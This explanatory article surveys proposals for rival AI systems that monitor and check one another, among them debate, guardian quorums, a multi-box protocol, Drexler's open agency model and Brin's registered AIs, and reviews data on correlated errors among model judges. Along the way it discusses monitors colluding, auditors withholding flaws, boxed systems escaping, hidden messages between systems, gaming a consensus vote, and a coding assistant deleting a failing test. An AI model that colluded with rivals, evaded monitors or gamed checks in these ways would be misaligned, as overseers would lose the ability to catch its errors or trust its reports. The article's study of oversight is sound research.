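# Rival AI systems that monitor, simulate and check one another

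## What the proposal is and where it came from

A multi-party adversarial system consists of several AI systems, or parties, with opposed rewards or roles, each assigned to detect and check the others' misconduct. Engineers, AI researchers and at least one novelist have proposed versions of it as a way to use AI that people cannot supervise unaided or prove trustworthy. Much work on AI safety tries to make the individual system reliable. Under this proposal, developers would still want reliable systems but would trust none of them alone. They would count a plan or an answer as safe only after rivals with a reason to find fault had examined it. Many companies handle money in a similar way, with one employee approving a payment and another making it.

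Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, explains the difficulty with an analogy borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child for now, and some want the money. The child cannot reliably tell them apart, but can get them to criticise one another, and may then need to verify only a few basic facts to find the best one. Karnofsky says it is uncertain whether an eight-year-old could follow the arguments.

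### Monitoring, simulating, upgrading

The idea has no canonical text. Its various authors describe three activities, and few of them give equal attention to all three.

Every version of the proposal involves monitoring, in which one party reads another's answers, plans, code or internal workings and reports what looks wrong. This should expose misconduct before it does serious harm. Karnofsky gives an example from computer security, where a capable system might notice weaknesses in software and keep them secret for its own later use. Developers could train several other systems that are rewarded only for finding and patching such weaknesses, and each would have to find something the others missed to score even moderately well. A system that kept a discovery to itself would give up nearly all its reward, and it couldn't be sure that its rivals would stay quiet too.

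Simulating can mean two things. A party, or the people in charge, may run a model of a rival to predict what it will do, or run a simulated conflict between parties to learn who would win or how an attack would go. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, imagines wargames inside sealed simulators, where some systems search for military strategies that bring destruction or power while competing systems search for ways to thwart them first. The aim is for people to learn which defences to build without anyone having to fight. Wargaming is much more demanding than monitoring because it needs a model of the world, whereas a critic can work from the plan it is given.

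Upgrading means improving the parties against one another, so that none outgrows its rivals' ability to check it. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) suggests letting AIs reproduce if they become more capable and behave well. They would split into smaller successors, sized to keep the competition fair. He concedes that this part could be tricky.

### The basic concepts

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make the error message go away, instead of repairing the fault, is not aligned in that task.

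Such behaviour can come from the way developers train these systems. As Karnofsky describes it, a system attempts a task, receives a signal about how well it did, and a training procedure strengthens or weakens the connections in its artificial neural network accordingly. This signal, the reward, reflects what the people scoring the answers believe, which may differ from the truth. If they share a mistaken belief about a medicine and give higher scores to answers that agree with it, training reinforces both the wrong answer and the habit of telling people what they expect to hear. A multi-party system adds an opposing reward, which an auditor earns by showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

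Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans by a wide margin at nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaZero already does this in the narrow domain of Go. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that a person who sees one of its moves cannot judge it without being roughly as strong as the program. A superintelligence would put people in the same position in engineering, law and military planning. The capability gap is the difference in strength between a system and its overseer.

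Irving and his co-authors also saw a way around the gap in Go. A second copy of AlphaZero answers the move, the first replies, and they play to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score. Their proposal, debate, applies this to questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, a human or AI that decides which side is right, and each system is rewarded for winning. The rules of Go determine the winner perfectly, but a human judge has no such rules to rely on.

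Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. A game is in equilibrium when no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice names a destination, Bob may name another, and the judge can correctly rank any two. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob names a better one and wins. So she names the best, and Bob loses whatever he says. This is an equilibrium, and the judge learns the best destination without having surveyed them all.

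Parties collude when they are supposed to check each other but instead cooperate in a way that harms those relying on the check. For example, two systems might inspect each other's code, with the finder of each flaw gaining 1 point and the other system losing 1. Within that game, agreeing to stay silent can't increase their combined reward, which is always zero. But training can leave a system with aims beyond the game. If both systems want less supervision, both may do better by reporting nothing. Shared error can look identical from outside, but it happens without any agreement, when two systems trained on the same data overlook the same flaw.

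### How the idea developed

The proposal's political precursor is the separation of powers, which lets each branch of government obstruct the others so that citizens need not rely on any one official's virtue. David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, has made this comparison the longest and taken it the furthest. He sees the same mechanism in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, which all use regulated competition to catch errors. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for the magazine *Reason*, Brin adds that people already use lawyers this way, as clever predators set against each other on their behalf.

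A separate line of thought begins with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology. In his 2025 essay, Drexler recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the concept. As Drexler describes it there, engineering checks and balances among diverse AI systems that are individually untrustworthy but robustly non-cooperating can produce trustworthy answers from the whole. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) also says that Minsky, who was chairing Drexler's doctoral committee, suggested a write-up, but it gives the subject only as "managing untrustworthy AI systems" and doesn't mention several systems checking one another. Both accounts are Drexler's own memories, written some 25 and 35 years later. They are decent evidence that he was thinking along these lines early, but weaker evidence that the idea already had its present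 form.

Users of the internet forum LessWrong debated Brin's version of the proposal in 2009, in a thread titled *Friendlier AI through politics*. Brin had written an essay picturing "a great diversity of mega minds" that compete under civil rules and hold each other to account, a process he calls reciprocal accountability. Much of the thread was dismissive. One objection was that Brin's AIs already refrain from using force on each other, which means somebody must first have solved a good part of the alignment problem. Another was that safety requires more than two AIs, but the American government quickly decays into two parties, which suggests that Americans do not understand their own checks and balances well enough to copy them. It is also unclear whether Brin had the idea first, since a commenter claimed to have raised it at a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence.

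The Foresight Institute's blog post on the same essay, *Mind Children*, traces this way of thinking to Hans Moravec's book of that title, published nearly twenty years earlier. It also takes up an objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, who argued that humans care about belonging to a society because they evolved in social groups, and that an AI will not care unless somebody builds in that motive. The post accepts this but replies that gratitude is irrelevant, because the advantages of civilisation would leave a rational AI no choice but to join. This answers Anissimov only if the civilisation worth joining includes humans. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, later published the book *Gaming the Future*, which expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. A reply to the book, *Cooperation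 with and between AGIs* (2022), points out that the AIs might check one another scrupulously and still behave towards humans as one unchecked government.

By then others had turned the loose political idea into something researchers could test. In 2018 Irving and colleagues at OpenAI gave debate exact rules and identified the claim it depends on, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiment. A year later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent and could consist of many specialised services. On collusion, he concluded that in a suitable architecture, adding untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer, because any one critic might disrupt a joint deception. His 2025 essay develops this into a division of labour in which AI systems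 compete to propose, criticise, carry out and oversee plans, while humans choose among the plans.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped make the idea a standard part of discussions of AI risk. He lists "AI checks and balances" as one of three main hopes, alongside reading the internal workings of AI systems and deliberately limiting what they can do. He does not claim to know how the hopes weigh against the difficulties, and he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

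In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) still complains that none of the people rushing AI forward seems to have considered his method. That is hard to accept given the work on debate and Drexler's reports, although neither adopts Brin's society of AIs with their own identities and resources. In debate and in Drexler's architecture, developers assign the roles and decide what each party sees, whereas Brin's AIs would be actors in the world. Brin now admits that AIs, though they will easily grasp the idea of splitting into independent units, may find it hard to keep those units separate enough to compete sincerely.

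### What the proposal assumes

No developer has publicly described a complete working system that monitors, simulates and upgrades rivals in this way, but parts of one exist. Game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves, and Karnofsky cites an experiment in which an AI's critiques of its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately. For such parts to form a dependable safeguard, seven assumptions would have to hold, though some versions of the proposal don't need all of them. Debate, for example, doesn't require wargames.

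1. The parties fail differently. Suppose three inspectors each miss one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, all three overlook the same flaw once in a thousand cases. If they have the same blind spots, it is still once in ten, and the second and third inspectors have added nothing.

2. Exposing a rival pays. Brin would reward informers with memory, processing power or access to other resources. The reward has to outweigh whatever a party could gain by keeping quiet, including gains that its developers never thought of.

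3. The judge can tell who is right. Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Without that, the parties are competing to be persuasive, and truth is only one of the ways to persuade.

4. Rivals can be predicted. A model of a rival is useful only if it stays accurate in situations where nobody has yet observed the rival, since those are the ones that worry people. This assumption sits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme. Karnofsky counts it as a safeguard that one system cannot confidently foresee what another will do, because a party that cannot count on its rivals' silence has less to gain from its own.

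5. Simulated conflicts match real ones. A game of Go on a computer is a real game of Go, because the rules are the whole of it. A simulated cyberattack or war leaves things out, and a party that knows what the simulator omits could prepare its attack there.

6. Strength stays comparable. Brin wants successors of matching size. Karnofsky asks for less, since he thinks that weaker systems with different abilities could still make deception harder for a strong one. He also expects that checks which work at first may break down if developers keep building more capable systems.

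7. The parties do not collude. Drexler thinks that designers can readily arrange this by making the parties numerous, diverse and short of information about one another. Karnofsky treats it as an open danger: even an auditor might serve its own unintended aims best by not warning humans about the worst problems it finds.

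## How the proposed systems are built

At least six designs specify who would check whom. They range from a scheme for training one chatbot to a society of AIs with registered identities. Three were offered tentatively in forum posts, one appears in a paper with a mathematical proof, and two come from long-running series of essays. None includes an experiment. To build any of them, someone would need to know who the parties are, what each can see, what earns it a reward, what it may do to the others and who makes the final decision.

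### A prosecutor and a defender

*A Proposal for AI Alignment* (2023), a post on LessWrong, models oversight on a criminal trial. The Agent is the AI that developers want to align, such as GPT-4. The Police is a separate model that reads the Agent's inputs and outputs before anyone uses them. When it finds misconduct, it punishes the Agent through reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment) and earns a reward for doing so. On its own, the Police would earn the most reward by punishing everything, which would make the Agent useless. A third model therefore acts as a defence lawyer, though it is called the Defendant. It reads the same material and earns its reward by rewarding the Agent for behaviour that isn't bad.

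Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car, and the Agent explains. The Police calls this help for thieves, and the Defendant calls it help for someone who has lost a key. The Agent can't be both punished and rewarded for the same answer, so the Judge reads the exchange and rules. If the answer fails, the user never sees it. At first the Judge is an AI trained on labelled examples of bad responses. Once disputes become less common, a human takes over and reviews only the cases on which the Police and the Defendant disagree. Developers train the Police and the Defendant alongside the Agent to keep the capability gap small, and leave all the checks running after training ends.

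The author says which outcomes bring rewards and punishments but doesn't give their sizes. In the table, a plus is a reward, a minus is a punishment and a question mark is a payoff the author doesn't state. The Judge has no payoff.

| Police says | Defendant says | Judge rules | Agent | Police | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | not consulted | − | + | ? |
| good | good | not consulted | + | ? | + |
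| bad | good | bad | − | + | − |
| bad | good | good | + | − | + |
| good | bad | bad | − | − | + |
| good | bad | good | + | + | − |

The last two rows, where each model argues against its usual side, follow from the general rule that the model with the correct assessment gains.

*A Proposal for AI Alignment* claims that directly opposite goals make cooperation between the models impossible. The claim is less plausible because the game it describes isn't zero-sum. If a rewarded model gains 1 point and a punished model loses 1, then when the Judge upholds the Police's complaint, the Police gains 1 while the Agent and the Defendant lose 1 each, for a total of −1. When the Judge rejects the complaint, the total is +1. The Agent and the Defendant are allies in these ordinary disputes because they win and lose together.

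In a dispute, the Police's and the Defendant's scores sum to zero. Whether their interests stay opposed outside disputes depends on the scores left as question marks. If giving in loses no points, each agreement earns the pair 1 point in total and each dispute earns them 0. They would do better by taking turns to give in, whatever the Agent had done, and no dispute would reach the Judge. If giving in loses 1 point, the same as losing a dispute, the pair's game is zero-sum, but neither has a reason to give in because disputing can't lose them more and they might win. The human would then have to judge every answer, which the scheme was supposed to avoid.

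Making undisputed cases worth less than disputed ones would solve this problem. If an undisputed verdict moves half a point from one model to the other, their payoffs always sum to zero, and the Defendant gives in whenever it estimates its chance of convincing the Judge at below one in four. But the post contains no such rule, so its payoffs don't support the claim that cooperation is impossible. The proposal also relies on the assumption that the Police and the Defendant would refuse to let the Agent tamper with their reward signals, which would be an easy way to bribe them.

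A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the scheme assumes an aligned judge. If developers can train a Judge to tell good behaviour from bad, they could train the Agent the same way and drop everything else. If they can't, they need a second judge to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. The author replied that the real Judge is a human, that the AI judge is an optional aid for the early stage when the models are still weak, and that the other roles exist to save the human's time. Having a human Judge stops the regress, but the human must understand why a clever output is harmful and resist manipulation by a clever Police or Defendant. The author concedes that this may become impossible as the models improve, and suggests that the Police and the Defendant might each need a Police and a Defendant of their own, which would restart the regress.

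### Guardians that must agree

Another LessWrong proposal would divide authority among several extremely powerful AI guardians. Its author calls it speculative and is not confident that anyone could implement it. Different organisations would develop the guardians separately, using different architectures and training, but the guardians would be about equally powerful. Each guardian would audit the others for deception, unusual plans and attempts to gain power. It might also read their internal reasoning, if researchers learn how to do this well enough. Several guardians would have to agree before any of them took an important action, and the others would scrutinise any guardian that broke the rules.

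The author argues that a catastrophe would then require more than half of the guardians to turn harmful, hide this from the others and stay coordinated for a long time. This is true only if the majority can stop a minority. A vote can restrain a guardian only if that guardian needs something from the others, for example if each of them holds part of the password to a power station. The proposal doesn't say what would make a guardian need the others' approval before acting.

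It also doesn't specify how many guardians must agree. With five guardians and majority rule, three harmful ones can approve any action. If all five must agree, a single sound guardian can block a disastrous action, but a faulty one can also block an urgent repair to the power grid.

The guardians receive no reward for catching each other. They do it because their developers designed them to, so the system depends on at least this part of their training having worked. The author acknowledges several other weaknesses. Guardians from different laboratories might still develop the same goals, such as self-preservation or control over the channels of oversight. They might coordinate through markets or other shared surroundings without exchanging messages. Humans would have to settle disagreements between guardians, and a capable guardian could overwhelm these humans with complexity. The author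 also considers the power to isolate or shut down another guardian dangerous.

### Superintelligences in separate boxes

In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) leaves humans out of the decision altogether. He thinks humans may be unable to evaluate proofs of a superintelligence's alignment, and that a superintelligence might trick them into accepting a false one.

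His protocol begins with several very different superintelligences, each in a sealed "box". They can't communicate with people or directly with each other. Their only outlet is a shared record, where a system can post a proof that it is aligned, a request to modify its own hardware or software, or a report that another system has hidden a message in a post. The other systems vote on each post. Every system can read the posts, but none can see how the others voted. External monitors attach to every proof a description of the system's actual hardware and software, which the system can't edit.

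The systems modify themselves step by step until one can prove that it is aligned. Voters check whether a modification would make the system more able or more willing to escape and, if it involves hardware, whether it fits the budget, but not whether it brings the system closer to alignment. Correct votes raise a system's reputation and incorrect ones lower it. Exposing a hidden message raises it by an extremely large amount, and the protocol immediately terminates the sender. Negozio assumes that all the systems want to leave their boxes. A system gets out when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have validated its proof.

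The protocol must also determine which votes were correct. Its method resembles the way a professor might test students who miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars have to guess. Similarly, the protocol looks for the largest set of systems whose votes usually match and treats the majority vote of this "consistent group" as the truth.

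Negozio proves that, under certain assumptions, the consistent group will contain all the honest systems and no others. One assumption is that honest systems make independent errors, each at a rate below one half. Another is that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly 50% of the time. Two honest systems that each err 10% of the time are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, so they agree 82% of the time. A threshold between these two rates of agreement separates honest from dishonest systems once there are enough votes to average out luck. With n systems, m items and a margin γ for luck, the probability of finding exactly the honest group is at least 1 − n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²). For ten systems with the error rates above, a threshold of 66% and γ = 0.15, this lower bound reaches 99% after just over 200 items.

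The proof depends mainly on the 50% figure, which is doubtful. The systems can only vote yes or no, which undercuts Negozio's argument that isolated liars have infinitely many falsehoods to choose from and no way to settle on one. Two liars who always give the wrong answer will always agree with each other, and so will two systems that approve everything. If such a bloc outnumbers the honest systems, it becomes the consistent group and its votes count as the truth. If the two groups are the same size, the paper's pseudocode picks whichever it finds first. A system could also join the honest group by voting honestly on 200 routine items, then lie only about the proof that matters. Honest members might still outvote it, but the theorem doesn't limit how many such systems the group could contain.

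The protocol is also unfinished. Negozio gives no values for the rewards, the penalties, the agreement threshold or the number of validators. He doesn't explain how to make superintelligences that are different enough or how to build a box that holds them, and he admits that keeping several increases the risk that at least one escapes. If full alignment is impossible, the process runs forever and releases nothing. After the first release, a released system audits each later candidate. In the pseudocode, the auditor is always the first system released, so a mistake about that system would weaken every later check.

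One of his rules bars any system from starting with free use of a large memory, because it could then simulate the others and copy their votes. This rule conflicts with versions of the proposal in which rivals simulate each other.

### A division of labour under human choice

Drexler intends the division of labour in *The open agency model* for large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. For a drug, several AI models would propose research plans and criticise each other's. Humans would choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems would monitor spending, milestones and regulatory compliance, and report to the humans, who could revise the plan.

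In these designs, the AI systems have little power over each other. A critic can expose a bad plan and a monitor can report an overspend, but neither can punish or terminate another system. Designers also limit which systems can communicate, which is one of several conditions that *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets to prevent collusion. Humans see the plans directly. Drexler says in a comment on the Alignment Forum that being able to interpret a proposal is important, and that understanding the process that produced it is less important. A critic of the model disagrees because a perfectly readable plan can still be deceptive, and would also examine the planner's internal activity for signs of deceit.

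Drexler's systems compete, but he doesn't say what they are rewarded for. Rewarding a critic for every flaw it reports would give it a reason to invent some, and rewarding it for agreeing with the humans' final choice would give it a reason to flatter them.

A commenter on *The open agency model* also doubts that choosing among proposals gives people much control. A serious plan contains at least kilobytes of information. Even if people could read four billion plans, picking one would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what they want. The commenter suggests showing people two plans at a time, asking which is better and using the answer to generate the next pair. Reading four billion plans this way would yield two billion bits. This is a good argument against relying on selection alone, though Drexler's model also includes criticism and revision.

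A harder objection is that dividing the work into narrow services may leave none of them clever enough to solve the problem. If one is clever enough, probably the one that writes the plans, then the whole alignment problem applies to that service. Drexler answers that the planner only makes proposals, which others can reject. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he even claims that no component is critical. The humans who choose among the plans seem to be an exception, because a plan that fools both them and their advisers goes ahead.

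Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. A system that used copies of one model in every role would still fit the architecture, but it would lack the diversity that his argument against collusion depends on.

### Registered rivals in an open society

Brin argues that AIs can compete as members of society only if each is a distinct individual that others can hold responsible. In his WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability should have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a core that stays in one specific piece of hardware even if most of the AI's work takes place elsewhere. Customers and rival AIs could query the kernel to confirm which AI they are dealing with. Brin prefers hardware because he expects AIs to learn to forge software identities,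 perhaps even those on a blockchain. A weaker AI would need an AI with a kernel to vouch for it.

The registered AIs would inspect each other's operations and report bad behaviour. Nobody would have to define bad behaviour in advance. An AI would earn a reward when its report stopped something harmful. The main punishment would be a boycott, in which people, companies and other AIs refuse to do business with anyone who lacks a valid kernel. An AI could lose its kernel through a legal process, or because the owner of the host computer disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself or operate as an outlaw. Brin expects boycotts to spread much faster than parliaments can pass laws.

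Brin openly declines to design the courts, though his more recent work goes a little further. Brin's (2026) blog summary of his book *AIlien Minds* refers to "disputation arenas", formal adversarial processes for testing what AIs claim and do. In the Techstrong TV interview *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he calls for a unique digital licence for every AI agent. Neither source explains who would preside over an arena or what would happen to an AI that made a false accusation.

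The boycott needs no central authority, but it works only on AIs that want to trade. An AI that steals what it needs, or runs an unregistered copy of itself, loses little from being boycotted. The rewards also conflict with Brin's requirement that rivals be roughly equal in strength, because an AI that wins processing power for each successful denunciation will gradually outgrow the others. If a few companies own most of the computers that house the kernels, their right to disown an AI gives them much of the concentrated control that Brin wanted to avoid.

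### A population of the strong and the weak

The last design is meant to produce restraint during training. ozb, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what would happen if developers trained an AI to survive among agents of very different intelligence, where nearly every agent could expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. The environment would reward a version of tit-for-tat with an added bias towards cooperation. In tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates first and then copies the other party's last move. Agents would feed on resources that they could secure only by working together. Several weak agents could unite to defeat a strong one, and each AI would learn to detect and defeat newcomers that threatened the balance.

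The design is meant to teach an agent to respect weaker beings because it wants stronger ones to respect it. No judge rules on its behavior. The agent sees what its environment shows it of the others, earns reward by surviving and thriving, and may cooperate with the others, retaliate or join an alliance against them.

Whether weaker agents can together beat a stronger one depends on the kind of contest. If strength adds up, three agents of strength 2 beat one of strength 5, though not one of strength 7. In chess it doesn't add up, since a hundred beginners voting on each move would still lose to a grandmaster. A contest between a superintelligence and many weaker systems could be of either kind, and ozb doesn't say which the training environment should contain. Retaliation deters an agent only if it expects to meet its victim again, or to meet others who have heard what it did, so tit-for-tat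 doesn't deter an agent that can cheat a stranger and disappear.

The biggest doubt is whether an agent would keep behaving well after training. If it behaves well because someone stronger may always turn up, it loses that reason once it learns that nobody stronger exists. Training would need to give it a lasting habit of respect that extends to humans it never met in the simulation. The one person who replied compared the idea to a "simbox", a sealed simulated world for training AI, and said that the leading AI laboratories' systems are already connected to the outside world. ozb presented the idea as a question, said that they had not thought it through and had read little of the literature, and proposed no test.

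### The six designs compared

Humans have final authority in three of these designs. Of the other three, one gives it to a voting bloc of AIs, one to courts that nobody has designed, and one doesn't give it to anyone.

| Design | Parties | What each sees | Reward | Power over others | Who decides | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly opposing models | Agent, Police, Defendant, Judge | The Agent's inputs and outputs | Police gains by punishing the Agent, Defendant by rewarding it | Police and Defendant shape the Agent's training; a bad verdict blocks its output | An AI judge at first, then a human | Size of payoffs; payoff for giving in |
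| Separate guardians | Several powerful AIs of comparable strength | Each other's behaviour, perhaps internal reasoning | None stated | Withhold agreement; perhaps isolate or shut down | Several guardians for actions, humans for disputes | Votes needed; what makes a vote binding |
| Multi-box protocol | Isolated, diverse superintelligences | Proofs, requests and reports, but no votes | Reputation and release | Validate proofs, block modifications, trigger termination | Majority of the consistent group | All numerical settings; how to build the boxes and ensure diversity |
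| Agency architecture | Proposers, critics, executors, overseers, humans | Information relevant to the role | Competition, with no stated prize | Criticise and report | Humans | Rewards; how different the models must be |
| Registered AIs | Individual AIs with a kernel in hardware | Each other's identity and operations | Memory, processing power, other resources | Denounce and boycott | Some form of due process | Courts; penalty for false accusations |
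| Mixed population | Agents of widely varying intelligence | Whatever the environment reveals | Survival and shared resources | Retaliate or unite against a stronger agent | Nobody | The environment; how restraint carries over to humans |

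## Monitoring: what rival systems catch and what they all miss

The value of monitoring depends on what the monitor receives, how it scores that material, what happens when it flags something, and how much harm a false alarm does. For *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) built a small document-writing system that makes each step visible.

### From reading to flagging

In Waites' system, a model called the Composer writes a draft from source documents. The Corroborator receives the draft, the sources and the task description, checks each factual claim and returns a verdict of substantiated or fabricated. A single unsupported claim makes the verdict fabricated, which sends the draft back with an explanation. Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which receives the draft and the task but not the sources, and scores the draft from 0 to 100. Drafts that score below 85 also go back. Waites hides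 the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that evidence exists may accept a claim that the draft itself never supports. The software enforces this by giving the Critic no way to retrieve the sources.

Across 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator judged 733 documents and rejected 52% of them. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign that the check can tell good drafts from bad ones, but rejecting drafts at random could produce the same split. He had no funds for a panel of experts to compare with the Corroborator, so nobody knows how many fabrications it missed.

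In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from a file that held only titles, authors and snippets from a partly failed search. The Corroborator correctly rejected the first draft, which contained invented themes. It also rejected the second, in which the Composer admitted that the file didn't suit the task and asked for clarification. That rejection looks like a false alarm. The third draft listed the search results, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, which scored 85, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives.

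A false alarm in this system leads to one more draft, which adds little expense because a completed project cost 29 cents in fees on average. A false alarm does far more harm when it halts something people rely on. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes markets of AI agents in which a flag could pause all non-essential activity.

### The arithmetic of several watchers

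*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the probability that a bad output gets through as Pr(W) × Pr(V | W), where Pr(W) is the probability that the worker's output is wrong and Pr(V | W) is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output. If a coding system introduces a flaw in 10% of its changes and the verifier passes 20% of those flaws, 2% of all changes are both flawed and approved. Pr(V | W) depends on which mistakes the worker makes, so a verifier that catches 80% of flaws in general could still miss most of the flaws made by a system whose training resembled its own.

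Suppose three watchers each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of failures. Now suppose 10% of failures lie in a blind spot common to all three. Each watcher misses all of those and, independently, one in nine of the rest, so it still misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% overall. But all three now miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1% of failures, more than twelve times as many. Testing the watchers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

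Adding a fourth watcher with the same blind spot would lower the share that all the watchers miss only from 10.12% to 10.01%, and no number of such watchers could bring it below 10%. Each one would also add false alarms. If each watcher independently flags 5% of harmless cases, at least one of three will flag about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³), and at least one of ten will flag about 40%.

The people in charge can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag before they respond. The table shows the results for three watchers and 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, if false alarms are independent.

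| Flags needed | Harmful actions missed, independent misses | Harmful actions missed, common blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 10 | 1,412 |
| Two | 10 | 13 | 72 |
| Three | 49 | 37 | 1 |

If one flag is enough to trigger a review, somebody has to review about 1,500 actions to find the harmful ones among them, which number 99 if the watchers are independent and 90 if they share a blind spot. Requiring two flags removes 95% of the false alarms, but independent watchers then miss nine more harmful actions. Watchers with a shared blind spot miss only three more, since they were already missing ten. These figures assume that every watcher is trying to catch failures, so they don't apply if a watcher cooperates with the system it watches.

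### How often models fail together

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

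κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

κ is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

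Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged the free-form answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen got 41%. A monitor that judged this way would be most lenient towards systems that make the same mistakes it does.

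Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong.

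More recent studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives n / (1 + (n − 1)r). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94%.

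Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of answers, each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. At that rate, two judges that each err 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of cases instead of 0.64%.

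Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap. Suppose two independent judges each err 5% of the time, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Both judges will usually answer the mislabelled items correctly and be marked wrong. Each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their recorded errors will have a correlation of 0.33 even though their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes barely changed the correlation among ten judges built from smaller models, but those judges erred on more than a third of cases, so a few wrong labels had less effect.

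Shared errors harm a majority vote more than a system in which any one monitor can raise an alarm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that investigates every dissent could find correct answers that a vote would overrule. Some of that 98.4% may reflect luck, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer about 99% of the time. An investigator would therefore still have to distinguish models that knew the answer from those that guessed it.

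Giving less weight to similar judges recovers some of the loss. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which found dependence within and across six model families, reports that this weighting made a three-judge panel more accurate than a simple majority vote did. But Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel and an independent one, even when given the right answers.

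### Why errors are shared, and what separate development could change

Developers train their models on much of the same text. Suppose a popular programming tutorial stores passwords insecurely, and thousands of websites copy it. A model trained on those pages may write the same insecure code, and a monitor trained on them may not flag it. Later stages of training can spread errors too. Raters at different companies may reward the same confident but mistaken answers, and some developers train one model on another's output.

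Models may also fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Kohli measured this difficulty by how much people disagreed, but in his main test it explained at most 13.5% of the shortfall. Nobody has yet separated the other causes. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training with rewards, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training alone probably doesn't explain the overlap among the leading models. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They add that proving cause and effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

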